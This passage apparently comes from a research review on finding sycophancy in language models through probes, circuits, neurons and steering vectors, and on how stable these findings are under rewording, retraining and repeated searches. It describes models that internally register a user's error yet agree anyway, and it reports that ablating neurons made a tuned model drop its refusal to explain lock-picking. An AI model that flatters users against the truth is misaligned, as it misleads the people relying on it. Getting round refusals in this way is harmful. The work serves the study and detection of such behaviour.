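The two truth directions were nearly perpendicular for simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, but they were more alike in the last layers for arithmetic and counting. Four differently worded instructions gave very similar directions. For example, one asked whether the statement was true or false, and another asked whether the model could evaluate it.

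The instruction to judge correctness explains only part of the change, because all four instructions also put "Answer:" after the statement. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer", the direction was closely aligned with the one from the plain statement. Changing the final colon to a period made little difference. Putting nonsense ("Green table running bright.") before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the direction a lot, though less than a real instruction did.

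Most of the shift depends on the "Answer" cue, probably because the model is then preparing a reply rather than just reading a sentence. The shared ending may also explain some of the agreement between the four instructions. A stronger test of wording would vary the ending too.

The shift affects how well probes work. At some layers, probes trained on plain facts became much less accurate when the prompt included the instruction. But instructions also helped some probes transfer. A probe trained on sums with two operations worked poorly on simple facts without an instruction, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt included one.

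Wording can affect tests of whether a sycophantic model still registers a user's error. Many truth probes are trained on plain statements, but a conversation may end with a question such as "Am I correct?", which the model is about to answer. If such a probe fails to detect the truth in the conversation, the model may still represent it along a different direction. Training the probe on prompts that end the same way as the conversation would help to rule this out.

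### Circuits after a paraphrase

Wording can change the circuit as well as the direction. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that rate text from 1 to 5. They traced the circuit for each task with the original prompt, then reworded the instruction. In another version, they also renamed the prompt's labels, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:".

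The table gives the Jaccard overlap of the top 100 edges. The ceiling for comparison is the overlap between circuits traced on two halves of the data with the same prompt. The floor is the overlap between circuits for different judging tasks, which was 24% to 49%. Random sets of edges overlapped by 5% or less.

| Model | Judgement | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
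|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grammar | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Similarity | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entailment | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Grammar | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Similarity | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Entailment | 65% | 54% | 43% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data. That is roughly right on average, but for similarity the reworded circuits fall 15 to 18 points short of the ceiling, which comes from comparing circuits found on two halves of the data. The ceiling may also be too low, since each half contained fewer than 100 pairs.

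Renaming the labels had a larger effect, reducing the overlap to about the level of circuits for two different tasks, even though the question hardly changed. The circuits still shared 51% to 66% of their components, but different edges connected them. A list of neurons or heads may therefore change less with rewording than a map of their connections.

Changing the answer format also had a large effect. For grammar judgements in Gemma-3-12B, the researchers analysed 17 attention heads from the circuits for a 1-to-5 rating and a yes-or-no answer, and found that only three belonged to both circuits. A sycophancy search that relies on lettered answers could miss heads that matter when the model replies in sentences.

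Wu and colleagues found an even sharper split in GPT-2 small. They traced a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences testing subject-verb agreement, written from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. One circuit-based patch favoured plural verbs in one sentence and singular verbs in another. The researchers argue that it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

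Training a model to have very few non-zero weights might force templates to share a circuit. In models trained this way, the overlap between templates did rise, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks. The models may just have been reusing the same parts for more purposes.

Méloux and colleagues found a milder effect from wording. Across their models and tasks, circuits from paraphrased prompts agreed with each other more than circuits from bootstrap samples did. The bootstrap circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. A light paraphrase probably changes the result less than a new template does, as the table above also suggests.

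### A shared core

Circuits can differ considerably and still share a core. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) traced 500-edge circuits in GPT-2 small for one sentence and five variants of it, plus a general circuit averaged over 1,000 sentences. All seven circuits shared 66 edges. Essentially none would be shared by chance, since the model has 32,491 edges. The average overlap between a sentence's circuit and the general one was about 0.3.

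The variants that the researchers call paraphrases are other sentences from the same dataset, with different names, objects and places. The shared core is therefore stronger evidence of stability across examples of one task than of stability under rewording.

For exam questions, Wu and Barez used real paraphrases, with GPT-4o rewriting each question in nine ways. They traced one circuit for each of the ten wordings and kept the one that best reproduced the model's behaviour on the original. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits chosen this way scored about 0.6 out of 1 for faithfulness with 1.3% of the edges. Circuits traced from the original wording alone needed about half the edges to reach that score. Picking the best of ten gives an advantage, but the best of ten random circuits did much worse.

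Averaging the scores over all ten wordings worked no better than using the original wording alone, possibly because it dilutes edges that matter for only one wording. This is more of a problem when explaining one particular reply than when looking for neurons that contribute to sycophancy in general.

A single feature can also keep tracking a personality trait after the text is reworded, though sometimes less strongly. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used contrasting reactions to the same situation to find one SAE feature for each of five personality traits. They then rewrote all 500 pairs of reactions for each trait, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure. The agreeableness feature was active on 157 more high-trait reactions than low-trait ones before the rewrite, and 160 more afterwards. The gap fell from 274 to 151 for neuroticism and from 132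 to 95 for openness, which is not far above their cut-off of 80. They tested only the features they had already selected, so a new search on the rewritten text might have chosen others.

### A search with several phrasings

These results suggest a procedure for a condition contrast:

1. Write at least six phrasings for each side. On the positive side, the user states the wrong answer in different ways. On the negative side, the user makes neutral remarks such as "I'm doing a quiz" or "This came up at dinner".
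2. Put exactly the same questions into every phrasing, keeping the ending and the answer format fixed.
3. Average the activations for each phrasing separately, then subtract every negative average from every positive one. Six phrasings a side give 36 differences from only 12 sets of runs. With 50 questions, that is 600 forward passes.
4. Report how much the 36 directions or neuron lists agree, as well as their average.
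5. Test the result on phrasings that played no part in the search, and repeat the search with another answer format.

If sycophancy directions varied with wording as much as Noël's did, this is roughly how closely two researchers' averages would agree if each wrote their own phrasings:

| Phrasings per side | Cosine between the two averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.79 |
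| 25 | 0.91 |

Near-synonyms should need fewer phrasings than this, but they also cover less of what real users write.

Averaging may not be enough for single neurons. In this invented example, each number is the increase in a neuron's activation over its activation on the neutral remarks.

| Neuron | "I think it's Sydney" | "I'm sure it's Sydney" | "It's Sydney, right?" | Average | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
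| J | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| K | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Neuron J responds only to "I think", yet its average rise is higher than neuron K's. Ranking neurons by their smallest rise across phrasings puts K first. Counting how many lists a neuron appears on also works, but the 36 lists aren't independent because each positive phrasing is used in six of them. A quirk of one phrasing can therefore put a neuron on six lists, so the method should also require the neuron to appear for most of the positive phrasings and most of the negative ones.

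The search also needs a control direction that carries no information about the concept. Noël makes one by giving each question's difference a random sign before averaging:

control = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ chosen at random as +1 or −1

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for question i on the two sides. The control goes through the same scoring as the real direction, many times over, and the real score should exceed the control average by at least two standard deviations.

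This test can be hard to pass. When Noël applied it to one published study of evaluation awareness, the control directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The words in that study's test prompts alone separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, so almost any direction related to format could score well. Picking the best layer also gave each control many chances to succeed.

The crossed design already includes another control. Subtracting the activations for one neutral phrasing from those for another gives a difference that reflects wording but not opinion. Neurons that rank high on both this difference and the main contrast probably respond to the wording.

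Buchan's experiment is a useful example of how to test a vector on new phrasings. Buchan extracted a sycophancy vector from prompts that cast the model as a friend, then applied it under a neutral prompt and under one that cast the model as an expert. Buchan steered at half the original strength to keep replies coherent in the less familiar settings.

Researchers should publish the exact prompt files and processing steps. Noël ran the analysis in 12 ways that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which tokens to average. The choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single factor. At one point, a change in how the prompt file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

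## Do the findings survive retraining, larger models and a second search?

Developers retrain their models often, and a list of sycophancy neurons from one version has little use if the next version relies on different ones. Lists from small models may not apply to large ones. Even within one model, a second search can return a different circuit that works equally well.

### Neurons before and after instruction tuning

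Herring and colleagues ran the same three contrasts on two base models and on their instruction-tuned versions. The table shows how many of the top 200 neurons each base model shared with its tuned version.

| Contrast | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 17 (8.5%) | 28 (14%) |
| Capital cities | 29 (14.5%) | 58 (29%) |
| Verb agreement | 39 (19.5%) | 24 (12%) |

This overlap is far greater than chance. Two random lists of 200 neurons would share fewer than two on average, even if every neuron came from the last three layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Still, most of the neurons changed, while their distribution across layers stayed similar. That similarity is weak evidence that any particular mechanism survived, because all three contrasts give the same late-layer profile.

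The turnover in verb-agreement neurons is surprising because base models already handle agreement well, so tuning should change little. The small number of prompts may be part of the cause. Herring and colleagues used only eight per side here, so noise alone could change many of the neurons selected near the cut-off. Searching the same model twice with different prompts would give a useful baseline. If those two searches also shared only a fifth of their neurons, tuning would explain little of the turnover.

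Switching the neurons off also affected the tuned and base models differently. The tuned Llama-3.2-1B refused to answer "How do I pick a lock?" but offered a guide once its listed neurons were off. In the base model, switching them off only changed the content of the reply. Herring and colleagues conclude that tuning gives existing structure a new function. But most of the base models rarely refused, so there was little refusal to remove. In the one that refused most, Qwen2.5-72B, switching the neurons off lowered the refusal rate from 35% to 21%.

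### Neurons that stayed while the heads changed

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* follows verb agreement through the 143,000 training steps of Pythia-1b and reports nearly the opposite pattern. The model was 99% accurate by step 2,000, but its circuit kept changing. At first, two attention heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Many of the neurons stayed in the circuit and began to feed the new head instead.

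At step 8,000, it took 42 neurons at the subject to account for at least half of the effect. At step 18,000 it took 21, all among the original 42, and 18 of those were still in the circuit at the end of training. In ten smaller Pythia models, a median of 85% of the smallest circuit's neurons appeared in the circuit at every checkpoint after step 8,000. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

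The overlap measure is generous because it counts 21 neurons from an earlier set of 42 as complete overlap, though the Jaccard overlap between the two sets is 0.5. Even so, these neurons were much more stable than those in Herring and colleagues' comparison. The Pythia researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the verb, using 400 sentence pairs, so a better score and more data may explain some of the difference. Successive checkpoints of one training run may also differ less than a base model and its tuned version.

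### Sycophancy heads after retraining

Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and it agrees with wrong users 3.5% of the time, down from 39%. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey reports that sycophancy and false statements still share 51 of their top 72 heads in the newer model, compared with 57 in the older one. Pandey concludes that the retraining masked the circuit without removing it.

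These counts don't compare the two versions' heads with each other. Each one compares two tasks within a single version, and in this invented example with lists of four, the difference matters:

| | Heads for wrong users | Heads for false statements | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 of 4 |
| Newer version | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6, 7, 8, 10 | 3 of 4 |

The overlap is the same in both rows, yet the versions share no heads. Two models with the same base weights probably share many of these heads, but Pandey's figures aren't enough to confirm it.

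Pandey also trained two models against sycophancy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. In the 1,000 training pairs, the preferred answer corrected users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. After DPO, a probe trained on examples of wrong and right users separated false from true statements almost as well as before. Its AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma, within the margin of 0.05 that Pandey had set in advance.

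The signal survived training that greatly reduced the behaviour. But the training adjusted only some of the attention weights, through a small add-on, which limited how far it could reorganise the model. Even if the probe is stable, its signal may now come from different heads.

In another pair of models, retraining made sycophancy worse. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original, but the correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.848. If the correlation stays the same whether sycophancy rises or falls, it can't explain the change. Pandey suggests that retraining acts on later components, which turn the signal into an answer.

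Herring and colleagues counted identical neurons in a base model and its tuned version, using contrasts unrelated to sycophancy. Pandey measured whether two tasks use the same heads within each tuned version. These findings are compatible, because tuning could change most of the neurons that respond most strongly while the two tasks still share heads. To find out whether neurons or heads are more stable for sycophancy, researchers would need to rank both in the same pair of models and compare each list across versions.

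### When in training the agreement appears

Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. After pretraining on general text, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then preference training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also have a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table gives sycophancy as a percentage.

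| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
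| Validates the user in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates examples, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from reinforcement learning. *No Matter Who You Are* also found that most of the increase in validation came from SFT.

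Yang and colleagues then used a sycophancy direction to look for the training data responsible. They scored each training example x as

s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v̂

where ā(x) is the model's average activation over the example's tokens, μ is the average over all the sampled training data, and v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. A positive score means that the example lies further along the direction than average training text.

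SFT and preference data had the same average score in SmolLM3 (0.025). SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001) and lower in OLMo 3 (0.052 against 0.066). But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that SFT exposes a model to more sycophancy in total.

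Preference training works through the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so the amount of data is a poor guide to its influence. In all three model families, preferred answers scored higher on the direction than rejected ones, so the preference data favoured it.

It is also unclear how much of the score reflects sycophancy. The top datasets often described named people and used words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly track warmth or personal detail. The behavioural tests are better evidence of when sycophancy appears, but they don't rule out a role for human preferences, because models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the SFT data.

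### Redundancy in larger models

Ablating the shared heads made Gemma-2-2B far more sycophantic, but replacing their outputs with their average outputs hardly changed the two 70B Llama models. Redundancy could explain the difference, since a larger model may have more parts that write the same signal, or parts that act as backups. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two known examples. Some heads in GPT-2 do little until researchers ablate the main ones, and in the "hydra effect", one component compensates for the loss of another.

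Suppose a model has a signal worth 4 logits against agreeing with a wrong user. This invented example shows how three tests would come out under different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Loss when the selected heads are off | Loss when the direction is removed | Gain from patching in the selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads write all 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Selected heads write 1, others write 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
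| Selected heads write 4, backups supply 3.5 if needed | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Selected heads write nothing, others write 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A small ablation effect is compatible with any of the last three rows. Removing the direction shows that the signal matters but doesn't identify which heads write it. Patching helps separate the cases because it adds the heads' contribution to a run that lacks it, so backup heads have no missing contribution to replace.

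The Llama-3.1-70B results look most like the second row, where most of the signal comes from heads not on the list. Ablation had little effect, removing the direction had a clearer effect, and patching restored only a small part of the difference.

Part of the reason is that Pandey lists only √N of a model's N heads, which is about 7% of the heads in a model with 208 but only 1.4% in a model with 5,120. To ablate the same share of heads in Llama-3.1-70B as in Gemma-2-2B, Pandey would have had to switch off 320 heads instead of 57.

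Pandey also tests ablating every head and then restoring the shared ones. In Phi-4, restoring one head out of 1,600 gave a sycophancy rate of 41%, compared with 1% in the intact model. Because this test produces far more sycophancy than the model normally shows, it isn't a good guide to how the model normally works.

Ablation can change a larger model more than a smaller one. When Herring and colleagues set 0.1% of neurons to zero, refusals fell from 86% to 18% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 78% to 8% in Qwen2.5-72B. The drop was smaller in Llama-3.2-1B, from 90% to 34%. The number of ablated neurons grows in proportion to the model, from about 130 at 1B to about 2,300 at 70B. Setting activations to zero is also a stronger intervention than setting them to an average.

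### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for competing circuits in GPT-2. Their main task uses sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Anna". They looked for a set of edges that could do the task with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name higher every time. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.04, while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Eight other sets of test sentences gave similar results, with overlaps between 0.05 and 0.11. The researchers conclude that a model has many working circuits for one task, all active in normal operation, so no single circuit is the mechanism for that task.

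However, in one of the paper's own checks, removing the first circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, even though about 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Accuracy should have stayed high if the second circuit worked independently inside the model. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the model interferes once the first circuit is gone.

Some of the non-uniqueness follows from arithmetic. Suppose six edges add 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 logits in favour of the right name. The sets {3, 1} and {2, 2} both add 4 but share no edges. With more than 30,000 edges, there are a huge number of such combinations, and a circuit counts as correct as long as it makes the right name more likely than the wrong one.

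A stricter test leaves fewer alternative circuits. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by only 0.06 when they just had to favour the right name. The lowest overlap rose to 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Many different circuits would therefore probably pass a sycophancy test that only compares "Sydney" with "Canberra".

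### When the search itself is at fault

Two searches can also give different results because one of them worked badly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures the faithfulness of circuits that contain 5% of a model's edges. Circuits found by a fast gradient method scored below 0.3 in 17 of 59 cases on the kind of data used to find them, and four of those circuits did no better than the fully ablated model. A version of the method that averages gradients over several steps had a median score of 0.90 and never fell below 0.3.

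Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once in GPT-2 small, including how they resampled the data, combined scores across prompts and pruned the result. They obtained many different circuits for a single task, and no method was consistently more stable than the others.

A circuit can also look unreliable on individual prompts because of how researchers measure its error. Wu and colleagues use unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness score and 1. If changing the prompt moves the full model's preference by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.45, unfaithfulness is 0.1. If the full model moves by 0.01 and the circuit by 0.05, unfaithfulness is 4, although the gap between them has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.04. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores tended to come from prompts where the full model showed the behaviour only weakly, and they consider this variation mostly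 harmless.

### A shared core with a changing periphery

The 20 circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues found for the names task shared only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit (0.15%). Appearing in all 20 is a strict requirement, since an edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each search would have only a 12% chance of appearing in every one. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost never share even one edge. The 11 shared edges alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time, so the searches did converge on a small core.

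The researchers reduced this core to three edges, which were 86.7% accurate on their own. The edges run from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head in layer 10, then to the output. Removing any one edge from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. This is puzzling if the three form a single chain, because removing one should already break it.

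Searches that couldn't use the three core edges averaged 52% on the whole task, but they succeeded when the researchers treated each order of the names as a separate task. The core therefore seems to be needed for a circuit that covers both orders, but not for one that covers a single order.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a similar pattern across prompts. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B, then traced which learned features produced each probe's score on 100 prompts. The traces differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the score appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

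Random features are an easy baseline to beat, because most features are inactive on most text. Some of the shared features also reflect the dataset more than the concept. For sentiment, the most informative feature appeared on 87 of the 100 prompts but was about equally active on positive and negative reviews. For truthfulness, one of the main features responded to place names, which were common in the test statements. The features that recur on every prompt may therefore reflect what the prompts have in common. The truthfulness result also transferred poorly to a second model. Ablating the features found only by tracing the probe lowered its score from 41.9 to 29.8 in Gemma but had almost no effect in Llama-3.2-1B.

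The best evidence that a second search for sycophancy finds the same components comes from Pandey, who repeated the head ranking with questions from another dataset. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 15 heads were the same. In Llama-3.3-70B, 61 of the top 72 were the same, a Jaccard overlap of 0.73. But a model has far fewer heads than edges or neurons, so two searches are more likely to pick the same ones. Both searches also used the same sentence template, so the repeat did not test whether the ranking depends on wording.

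### Steering vectors that work equally well

Steering vectors aren't unique either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tests vectors for traits such as formality and politeness by adding a random perpendicular vector to each one. This changed the steering effect by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. Researchers conventionally treat changes below 0.2 as negligible.

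If a small steering vector v has a roughly linear effect on a trait, that effect is about g · v, where g measures how sensitive the trait is to each direction. Adding a vector n changes the effect by about g · n, which is zero when n is perpendicular to g. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all random vectors are close to perpendicular to g, so many different vectors steer about equally well. For example, if n is random and the same length as v, v + n steers about as well as v, even though their cosine similarity is only about 0.71.

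The altered vector still contains all of v, so this test alone doesn't show that unrelated vectors work. Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors are stronger evidence that unrelated vectors can reduce sycophancy, because they did so while being nearly perpendicular to the vector built for that purpose.

Replacing a steering vector v with v + n changes each neuron's share of the direction and could change which neurons rank highest, even though the two vectors have nearly the same effect on behaviour. Successful steering is therefore not enough to confirm any list of neurons read off a steering vector.
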